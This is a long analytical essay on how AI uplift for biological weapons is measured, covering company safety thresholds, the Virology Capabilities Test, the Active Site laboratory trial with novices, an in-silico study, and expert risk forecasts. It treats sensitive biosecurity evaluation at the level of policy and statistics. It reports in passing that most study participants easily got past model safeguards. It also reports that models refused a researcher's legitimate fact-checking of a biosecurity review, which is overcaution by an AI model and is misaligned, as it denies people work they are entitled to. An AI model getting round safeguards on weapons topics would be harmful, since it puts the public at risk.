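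Anthropic went further the following month, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections. The relevant threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain weapons, including biological ones, and use them. The previous level mainly involved training models to refuse dangerous requests and defending against opportunistic theft of the model, while ASL-3 is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic's previous model had not needed these protections, but that the company had begun preparing them because it expected a coming model to reach the threshold.

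Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required ASL-3. Its policy calls for the stronger protections when a model crosses a threshold, and also when Anthropic cannot yet show that the model is far enough below it. The company called activating the protections a precautionary and provisional step. It had run ten biology evaluations on Opus 4, so the decision didn't depend on any single score.

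OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI described this as a precaution too, and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could give such help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* applies the same label to two models released in August 2026.

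These decisions can be consistent because "we cannot rule it out" and "it has not been shown" can both be true, as some invented numbers show. Suppose someone estimates a 20% chance that a new model would substantially help novices. Suppose also that 95% of models that would help outscore the experts on the VCT, as do 60% of models that would not, because written troubleshooting is easier than laboratory work. A high score then has a likelihood ratio of 95/60, or about 1.6, and raises the estimate from 20% to about 28%. A low score has a ratio of 5/40 and would reduce it to about 3%.

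A 28% chance is much too high for a company to say it has ruled out the danger, and much too low to demonstrate the danger. A low score would have let the company rule out the danger, or nearly so, which is why such tests were useful when models did badly on them. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence of danger but still thought Anthropic was largely justified in turning on its protections.

Whether 28% is enough to justify action is a value judgement, and the protections have drawbacks. When Turner tried to use AI agents to fact-check his biosecurity review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, and he eventually checked the facts himself.

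Outsiders also have trouble judging whether the companies estimated the danger well. Ho and Berg tried to interpret a trial in which Anthropic measured how much Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People without the model scored 25%, and Anthropic would have considered a fivefold improvement, to 125%, a sign of significant additional risk. Perhaps scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the scale.

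### Whether written advice replaces hands-on skill

Experts interpret the VCT results differently because they disagree about whether written troubleshooting can stand in for tacit knowledge and whether a lack of expertise is what stops attackers.

People use the term "tacit knowledge" loosely for both physical skill, which Ho and Berg call somatic tacit knowledge, and advice that experienced colleagues share informally but seldom publish. The VCT covers the advice but almost none of the physical skill. SecureBio thinks that models pieced the advice together from papers, online forums and patents. If so, the advice had been written down, though nobody had collected it. That weakens the claim that the VCT measures tacit knowledge in the strict sense. It also weakens the sceptics' case, because models could learn much of what experts had regarded as unwritten.

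A beginner has to recognise which details matter before asking for help, whereas the virologists who wrote the VCT questions already knew what to mention and photograph. SecureBio partly accepts this objection, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where only an expert could help. The Scale AI result gives the objection some support. Its novices started with questions written by experts and still scored only about half as much as the models alone, and describing a failed experiment from scratch should be harder.

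Multiple-choice tests also help by listing possible answers, which someone at a laboratory bench doesn't have. On the multiple-choice version of the LAB-Bench questions about faulty protocols, o3 scored 78% and human experts 79%, according to AI Frontiers. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions so that the test-taker had to supply the answer, and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that every model, including o3, the best of them, scored below the median expert's 42%. The comparison is rough because the two groups of experts were different, but it suggests that models' advice is less impressive when nobody has narrowed the options for them.

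Donoughe argues that tacit knowledge matters less than many scientists think. He writes that careful study has shown that scientists overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with each other, and how hard it is to put what they know into words. He doesn't give the data in his post, and he led the group that built the test. If scientists do overestimate their consensus, that is also a problem for the VCT, whose answer keys depend on consensus, although the blind reviews should have removed the worst cases. SecureBio also has some physical evidence that machines can do some of the work that would otherwise need trained hands. A laboratory robot assembled DNA by following a protocol that an AI had written. But someone who owns such a robot is already far better equipped than an amateur in a garage.

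Donoughe treats missing expertise as a major reason that past attackers failed. Ho and Berg describe the opposing view, that the obstacle is infrastructure, because a well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire secretly. The usual reply is that many people already have access to one.

This dispute can affect the size of the uplift because expertise and access to a laboratory are not independent. If they were, a tenfold gain on one step of an attack would be a tenfold gain overall, however hard the other steps are. But most people with access to a virology laboratory already have the training, so the help matters most to people who have a laboratory and lack the virology, such as technicians or biologists from another field. Nobody has published a good count of them. If there are many, the VCT scores are worrying even if models can't teach a complete beginner. If there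 are few, most of the newly available expertise goes to people without a laboratory to use it in.

Ho and Berg expected settling the question of physical skill to require trials in a real laboratory, such as the one the nonprofit Active Site later ran with novices. They warned that even these trials could overstate a model's help by supplying equipment that a real attacker would have to find, or understate it by giving participants much less time than a determined attacker would take.

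## The Active Site laboratory trial with novices

Active Site ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of the novices with AI models finished the core laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The models included o3, which had recently outscored 94% of the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. The result surprised most of the forecasters whose predictions appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

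Some readers concluded that models help amateurs much less than the models' test scores suggest. Others think the trial was too small to show this, or tested the wrong people.

### How the trial worked

The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About half were studying a biological science. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. The filters that normally block dangerous biology requests were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

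Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone, without a teacher or a written protocol. Staff told them what to produce and gave them an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but they had to work out the rest themselves. They could try each task as often as they liked. The network blocked email and chat for everyone, and also blocked AI tools for the internet group. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

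The trial's five tasks together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus was harmless and cannot reproduce on its own. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues named a single primary outcome, completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (known as molecular cloning) and producing the virus. This avoided the argument over which comparison should count that followed OpenAI's 2024 study. Two funders, the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum and the charity Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

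### What the novices managed

Nine people completed the core sequence, four with models and five without. A one-sided test of whether the models helped gave a p-value of 0.759. This means that if the models made no difference, at least four of the nine successes would be in the AI group about 76% of the time.

| Task | Internet only | Internet plus models | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
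| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI models and 63% of those without succeeded at growing cells, a significant difference (P = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues made several comparisons and did not adjust the p-values to account for this.

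The AI group's clearest gain was in speed. Half of the group had grown cells by about day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group. Averaged over everyone, including people who never succeeded, the AI group was about six days faster (P = 0.02). It also needed fewer attempts.

Hong and colleagues then divided the four main tasks into smaller steps and found that a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed 21 of the 22 steps. Active Site's plain-language summary gives the count as 16 of 17. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem because the steps, like the tasks in OpenAI's study, are not independent, and a small early advantage can show up again at every later step.

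Because so few people finished the hardest tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks using a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimate that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% chance that the true value is in that range, given the data and the model's assumptions. Under the same model, there is about an 85% chance that AI access helps at all.

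The same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The model's estimate is higher because it also uses results from tasks on which the AI group did better. This is sensible if how much the AI helps on one laboratory task predicts how much it helps on another, but it could mislead if the AI fails at a task that people cannot skip, and cloning may have been such a task.

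### What nine completions can rule out

Hong and colleagues expected completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The tasks proved much harder than the pilot work had suggested.

The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completions from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completions to about 17%. A new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

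The trial is weak evidence against a modest effect, and it excludes a large one only if the effect is measured in percentage points rather than as a ratio. In percentage points, the confidence interval for the core sequence runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better, which excludes the 21.6-point gain the trial was designed to detect. As a ratio, the interval extends to 2.62, so it does not exclude the planned gain, which was a ratio of 2.15.

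The two measures suit different questions. The data suggest that at most about seven more beginners in every hundred could do the work under the trial's conditions, which is somewhat reassuring. But someone who wants to use the trial to scale an existing estimate of the risk from amateurs can't rule out a doubling.

The trial also measured what novices could do without AI. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR that experts had disagreed a great deal about this. Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed all three core tasks, and more than half kept human cells growing. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for novices, because people usually learn it from a mentor.

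A worried reader might find the internet group's results more disturbing than the comparison between the groups. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that specialists risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard. But the trial provided the laboratory, and participants did not have to buy materials, set up equipment or combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that participants could have done the whole job on their own.

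### Why the models helped so little

Hong and colleagues interpret the trial as evidence of a gap between benchmarks and practice. They share a doubt raised about the Virology Capabilities Test, that a novice may not know what to ask, and add that a novice may not notice a wrong answer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that people learn a delicate procedure better by watching it than by reading about it. Over the weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

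The participants may also have used the models badly. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of its members never uploaded an image, such as a photograph of a failed experiment for the models to examine. The true share may be a little lower, because the count covers only OpenAI's and Google's models. Claude accounted for about a quarter of usage but had no way to export the files.

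Hong and colleagues found no significant link between success at growing cells and either the amount of text people exchanged with the models or the number of images they uploaded. If poor use were the whole explanation, we would expect people who used the models more to have done better. This is only weak evidence that poor use isn't the whole explanation, because the estimates are imprecise and people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

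Another explanation is that the models' advice was often wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, said models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This mattered most in cloning, where participants had to choose the right DNA pieces and chemicals. People with models requested materials sooner than people without, but were no quicker to request the correct ones.

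The results for the core tasks fit this explanation. Fourteen people with models produced virus, compared with nine without. All of them had already succeeded at cell culture, which was required before attempting virus production, so they needed only cloning to complete the full sequence. Four of the 14 succeeded at cloning, as did five of the nine. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the AI group lost its lead at cloning, where the models gave some of their worst advice.

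Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) support this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' transcripts. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

People who accept the trial's numbers can still disagree about how much a better chatbot would change the results, depending on why they think the novices failed. It could change them a lot if the novices failed because they followed bad instructions, but it would change little if they failed because they lacked hands-on skill.

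### Righetti's reading

Righetti treats the trial as a snapshot of mid-2025. He writes that it led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, and that AI-related biological risk now looks lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone.

But he also writes that the trial directly addresses only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. It does not cover a team of experts working on a new kind of weapon. He adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects. They measure both a model's ability and people's ability to use it, which may take months to learn. Other developers may also need months to build useful tools on top of the model.

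Righetti therefore advises AI companies to develop safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need for them. Safeguards take months to build, and using them early lets companies reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions they block. His advice is consistent with his lower estimate of current risk because it concerns future models.

### Novices or experts

Some people who work on biosecurity think the trial studied the wrong population. Someone with partial expertise can ask better questions and recognise bad answers, and so would benefit from a new model well before a beginner. Developers who wait until beginners succeed will act late. Past attackers were often not beginners. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax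 attacks.

Hong and colleagues suspect they got this result because novices lacked the knowledge to spot wrong answers, which supports part of this argument. The trial can't test that explanation, because nearly all the participants were close to beginners, although prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much models helped. OpenAI's 2024 study found larger gains for experts than for students, but it gave the experts a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse requests.

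The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could. There would be about 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but the expected number among the roughly 200,000 Americans with a biology PhD would be only 0.2. Novices might then account for most of the danger, even if each one is much less likely to succeed.

People who favour testing experts accept that there are more novices. But they argue that a model will help people with some training past their particular obstacles long before it can take a complete beginner through the work, so studies of experts would give an earlier warning. They add that malicious experts do exist, as the historical cases show, and that an expert's attempt would do more damage on average.

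The example has 1,500 times as many malicious novices as malicious experts, so if their attacks were equally harmful, the two groups would be equally dangerous when an expert was 1,500 times as likely to succeed. The gap cannot be that wide on the laboratory steps alone. In the trial, 6.6% of novices completed the core tasks without AI, so even an expert who always succeeded would be only about 15 times as likely to complete them.

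The gap could be much wider over a whole attack, because a real novice would also have to obtain the laboratory and materials. With invented numbers, if a novice's overall chance of success were one in 100,000 and an expert's were 2%, the expert would be 2,000 times as likely to succeed, and experts as a group would be slightly more dangerous than novices. Even if the expected number of malicious experts is 0.2, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one exists. The assumption that experts are exactly as likely as everyone else to want mass death is also a guess.

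Much of this dispute is about two separate questions: which group to test for early warning, and which group most of the danger will come from. Testing experts could show sooner that models are becoming dangerous, even if most of the eventual danger comes from novices.

Testing experts is harder, though, and no randomised laboratory trial with them seems to exist. Experts range from new postdoctoral researchers to professors with 20 years in virology, whereas novices are roughly interchangeable. One proposed solution is to compare each expert's performance on two matched tasks, one done with the internet alone and the other with a model. Half of the experts would start with the model. Righetti also wants researchers to begin piloting studies of experts now.

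### The computer-based study from the same month

Eight days after the Active Site trial was published, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. This is the Scale AI study, run with SecureBio, in which novices with models scored slightly above the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test. The tasks were done on a computer ("in silico"), with no laboratory work.

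Ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding problems, usually one each, with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, about three and a half times the rate without models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 5% to 28%. The largest gain was on a computer task about designing DNA fragments, from 17% to 78%. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. However, the best models usually did better alone than with a novice's help.

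Models gave no advantage on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start and only had to interpret it. The result is hard to interpret, because some of the models refused to answer and participants accidentally received incomplete instructions. But it raises the possibility that much of a model's value to a novice is in finding the right source.

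Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models don't explain why the results differ. A sceptic can argue from the two studies that high scores on computer-based tasks do not carry over to the laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws a milder conclusion, that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

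Zhang and colleagues draw a more worrying conclusion from their study. They argue that models may be lowering one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise. About 90% of their participants with access to models reported no difficulty getting past safeguards. They want developers and governments either to show that the models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to add much stronger protections. They also say that how their results carry over to a physical laboratory is an urgent, open question.

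*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) interprets the two studies together to mean that models are removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It then describes a case that neither study tested, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and pays trained staff or an automated "cloud laboratory" to carry it out. This would largely remove the physical obstacles in the Active Site trial. But the company could refuse the order, so how much this case matters depends on how well such companies check their customers.

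The results also don't divide neatly into intellectual and physical work. Choosing DNA pieces is intellectual work, but models misled people doing it in the laboratory trial. In the computer-based study, novices with models did very well on the DNA design task. One possible reason is that these novices could program and worked from a precisely written problem, while those in the laboratory trial had to describe the problem to the model themselves.

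### Models that nobody has tested this way

Participants in the laboratory trial could use GPT-5 for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with any later model, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which outscored every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test. There also appears to be no such trial of specialised biology tools such as Biomni Lab, which Hong and colleagues report makes significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols.

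The best available evidence about newer models is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the accuracy of models' advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026, and that a 2026 model recommended the correct DNA pieces and assembly method where an older model had recommended the wrong ones. These results show that the advice has improved, but not that novices would succeed with it.

If better advice on cloning had enabled all 14 people in the AI group who produced virus to complete the cloning task as well, 18% of the group would have finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference would have been statistically significant. As a forecast, 18% is too high, because cloning also takes practical skill and some of the 14 would have failed anyway. But the calculation shows that better advice on this one task could have changed the headline result.

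Repeating the trial for every new model would be impractical. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti says companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the cheaper benchmarks that companies run on each model. He acknowledges that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. If people can download the model, the developer could not take it back when a trial six months later found a large effect.

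## Forecasts made before the biology results were known

Forecasters had recorded their predictions before the Active Site result was known, which made it possible to see that the result surprised them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and tournaments to improve predictions about public risks, collected such predictions about AI and biology in two studies. In one, it asked how likely a human-caused epidemic would become if models passed certain tests, when most participants thought models were years away from passing. In the other, it asked people to predict the result of the Active Site trial, told them the result, and asked again about the risk of an epidemic.

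Both studies use conditional forecasts, which are probabilities stated in advance for an outcome, given a specified test result. Forecasters have to write down how much the result would change their estimate, a step that evaluation reports leave out. Someone who puts the chance of an epidemic at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if models pass a certain test, has given a pass a likelihood ratio of about 5 and can't easily claim later that the test was meaningless.

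### Epidemic risk with conditions attached

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. They asked for the annual probability in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert answered 0.3%.

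The survey then described 13 capabilities that models might gain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* charts six of them. For each, participants supposed that an evaluation in early 2026 had produced a particular result, then forecast the 2028 risk again. If models matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%. Several other scenarios produced increases of similar size, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

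In one scenario, which is much closer to a real attack, AI enables half of all non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk there at 1.25%, slightly below the figure for a high score on a written test. This is odd, because anyone who thinks hands-on skill is the main obstacle should find the influenza scenario far more alarming. Some experts may have taken a high score on the written test as a sign that models would soon be good at everything else. More likely, the medians of 46 people are too imprecise to rank scenarios with such similar estimates.

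The experts also forecast that two kinds of safeguard would cut the risk in the influenza scenario from 1.25% to 0.4%. Governments would require companies to keep frontier models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI, so the panel that forecast a large danger from AI also thought fairly ordinary rules could contain most of it.

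### The condition was already true

Most participants expected models to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040, and to match the virologists some time after 2030. When Williams and colleagues saw how much the experts' forecasts depended on the virology test, they worked with SecureBio to compare models with teams of virologists. In April 2025, two months after the survey closed, they found that o3 already matched the best team. The TIME article "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely" says the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and reports that the participants did not know SecureBio was testing models for this ability.

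Does the headline follow from the forecasts? In the strictest sense it does. A forecaster's overall estimate has to be an average over the cases where the condition comes true and the cases where it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that models match the virologists by early 2026, and *q* is the epidemic risk if they don't, then

0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *q*

Since *q* can't be negative, *p* can't be more than 20%. A forecaster who put *p* at 5% would have a *q* of about 0.24%. When this person learns that models have matched the virologists, the 0.24% no longer applies and their estimate should be 1.5%. (Group medians need not obey the equation, but each person's own answers should.)

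A forecaster has to average in advance over all the ways the condition could come true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates a related problem with elections. If the Democrats are more likely to win when the economy is already bad, then a forecast of the economy given a Democratic win will be pessimistic even if their policies do no harm. Similarly, an expert who hears that models will match top virologists by early 2026 may infer that AI is improving faster than expected in every respect, and raise the forecast for 2028 because of everything that would follow from faster progress. The 1.5% is then a forecast about a world of fast progress, and doesn't isolate how much o3 helps an amateur.

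In 2024, an expert might have expected any model that matched a team of virologists on a test to be something like a virologist. After using o3 and noticing its mistakes, the expert could reasonably decide that the test was easier than it sounded. But an expert who just wanted to get out of an awkward commitment would do the same, and an outsider can't tell the two apart.

TIME reported that the Institute planned to ask the same experts again, but it does not appear to have published their answers. Its survey about the Active Site trial provides some indirect evidence. That survey began no earlier than August 2025, when the virology scores had been public for months, and its median participant again put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The panel was different, and the question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, if the virology scores had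 affected experts as the conditional forecasts implied, the median would probably have been closer to 1.5%.

The 0.3% would make more sense if participants were counting on safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI had both strengthened theirs by the summer of 2025. But the 0.4% forecast also assumed mandatory checks on DNA orders, and TIME noted in its report on the survey that no law required them.

### Guessing the trial result

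The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the trial survey. They predicted what share of novices in each group would complete all three core laboratory tasks.

| Group | Internet only | Internet plus models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts | between the other two groups | between the other two groups | |
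| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters' median guess of 12% for the internet group is consistent with the data, since five successes among 76 people give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 15% for the true rate. The result for the group with models was more surprising. If that group's true success rate had been 27%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur about once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen about once in 280 trials.

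The virologists made the largest errors on both groups, but they predicted the smallest proportional benefit from AI, which was the closest to the actual result. They expected nearly a third of novices to succeed using only the internet, but fewer than a tenth did. They underestimated how hard their work is for outsiders, although people often accuse specialists of exaggerating this.

These results are too weak to show that superforecasters beat specialists in general. There were only 17 virologists, and none of the Institute's comparisons between groups was statistically significant. When the Institute repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the order of the three groups held in just over 75% of the samples. The Institute calls this robust, which seems too strong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports a larger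 test, which scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well.

Forecasters in the two biology surveys were far too slow to expect models to match virologists on a written test, and far too quick to expect them to help novices in a laboratory. A general tendency towards alarm or calm wouldn't explain both errors. More plausibly, they treated test scores and practical help as more closely linked than they were in 2025.

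### A large surprise and a small update

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial result. Twenty-six had lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The Institute claims in its summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down, but only 40% did.

The median forecast of the risk of an epidemic in 2028 fell by a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%, after the forecasters learned that the share of novices who succeeded with AI was about a fifth of what the median forecaster had predicted. They therefore treated the result as 1.5 times as likely in a world without an epidemic in 2028 as in a world with one. In absolute terms, they now expected one fewer epidemic every thousand years.

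That shift is tiny compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a gap of at least 200-fold. Changing the set of respondents could also move the median about as far as the trial did. One of the Institute's charts gives 0.2% where its text gives 0.3% because, according to a footnote, the chart covers all 77 forecasters and the text covers the 65 who answered twice.

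Forecasters could have several good reasons for not changing their estimates. The question counted accidental releases, such as a leak from a professional laboratory, and a trial of novices has no bearing on those. It also asked about 2028, while the trial tested models from mid-2025. Some people had expected a low success rate and learned little from the result. Others may have thought nine successes in total were too few to change their view, since the trial's confidence interval included a doubling of the success rate.

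Suppose, using invented figures, that someone's 0.3% forecast consists of 0.2% from accidents and trained attackers and 0.1% from novices. If the trial leads this person to cut the novice part to a fifth, the total drops to 0.22%, which rounds to 0.2%. So a fivefold surprise about novices can justify the small update that the survey found.

A novice also needs more than laboratory skill. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, combines five estimates to get the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. They include how many people would try, how many could make a virus, and whether the police or other defences would stop them. He estimates that the chance would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled a further 10% of science graduates to synthesise influenza and helped them write satisfactory attack plans. Eleven reviewers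 (six experts and five superforecasters) gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti's 90% ranges overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% for the lower figure and from 0.15% to 13% for the higher one.

The Institute doesn't explain why nine people raised their estimates after a reassuring result. A forecaster who expected almost no novices to succeed might have been disturbed that five did so without AI. Another, near the bottom of the range, might have raised an estimate after seeing how much higher everyone else's answers were.

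The most accurate forecasters responded in much the same way. The Institute picked the 15 forecasters, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, who had done best on 12 questions with known answers. Six lowered their estimates, eight left theirs unchanged and one gave a higher estimate. The group's median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These forecasters had started out somewhat less worried than the rest, but the difference was small compared with the spread of opinion.

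### What they would think of a worse result

The Institute also asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026, with the same design and newer models. If 5% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, the median estimate of epidemic risk was 0.3%. If 25% did, compared with 5% of those with the internet alone, the estimate was 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the earlier panel gave for a scenario in which half of non-experts made influenza.

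These three figures lie almost on a straight line that starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points for every percentage point of novices who succeed. On that line, two-thirds of the risk at a 5% success rate does not depend on whether novices can do laboratory work. This fits the small update and explains why fivefold uplift in the laboratory only slightly more than doubles the forecast.

The line doesn't fit the first round. The median forecasts were that 27% of novices would succeed with 2025 models and that epidemic risk was 0.3%, but the line gives a risk of about 0.74% for that success rate. Medians can mislead here, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to another. Forecasters may also have seen a jump from 5% to 25% in a single year as evidence of rapid progress, which would be more worrying than 25% on its own. Or many of them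 may never have connected their beliefs about novices with their beliefs about epidemics until they were asked about both together, in which case the 0.3% did not really reflect what they believed about AI.

### What stating a forecast first can settle

Once people know a result, they can easily believe they expected it. Without the survey, a virologist could have called the low success rates obvious, and anyone could have dismissed the trial as too hard to be informative. The forecasts show that the virologists did not find the low rates obvious beforehand. All three groups also raised their risk estimates as the imagined success rate went up, which shows that nearly every kind of participant accepted the trial as relevant.

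The rise from 0.3% to 0.7% in the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people adds at least 400 expected deaths a year. If one person would act at 0.3% and another would do nothing even at 0.7%, a fivefold result wouldn't change either position, so repeating the trial can't resolve their disagreement about policy.

The epidemic forecasts themselves are almost impossible to score. A year without an epidemic favours a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a factor of 0.997/0.985, or about 1.01, so it would take roughly 190 such years to favour the lower forecast by ten to one. Distinguishing 0.3% from 0.2% to the same standard would take about 2,300 years. An epidemic in 2028 would favour the 1.5% forecast over the 0.3% forecast by five to one. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) describes forecasters as useful for events with probabilities between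 about 5% and 95%, and these estimates are far below that range. It also warns that people may treat a small forecast as zero and take more risks.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that when someone estimates a very low risk, the chance of a mistake in their reasoning may be much larger than the estimate itself. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind the 0.005% forecast is wrong, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the overall risk is about 0.015%, three times the original estimate. The same correction barely changes a forecast of 1%.

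A yes-or-no question also leaves out how bad the epidemic would be. A 0.3% yearly risk of 100,000 deaths means 300 expected deaths a year, and a 0.3% risk of 10 million means 30,000, but the survey counts both as the same event. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to an article by Philip Tetlock and others, argues on these grounds that expert judgement and forecasting tournaments handle extreme risks badly. Tetlock is a co-author of the epidemic survey, so the objection applies to it fairly directly.

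Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question defines a catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a panel of 272 experts that MIT researchers consulted in late 2025. The panel judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10% even after the panel assumed cost-effective precautions. A yearly risk of 0.3% comes to only about 1.5% over five years. But the MIT panel counted losses above $100 billion and civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as catastrophes, and it assessed hacking and weapons together. Quoting the 0.3% or the 10% without its definition would mislead a reader.

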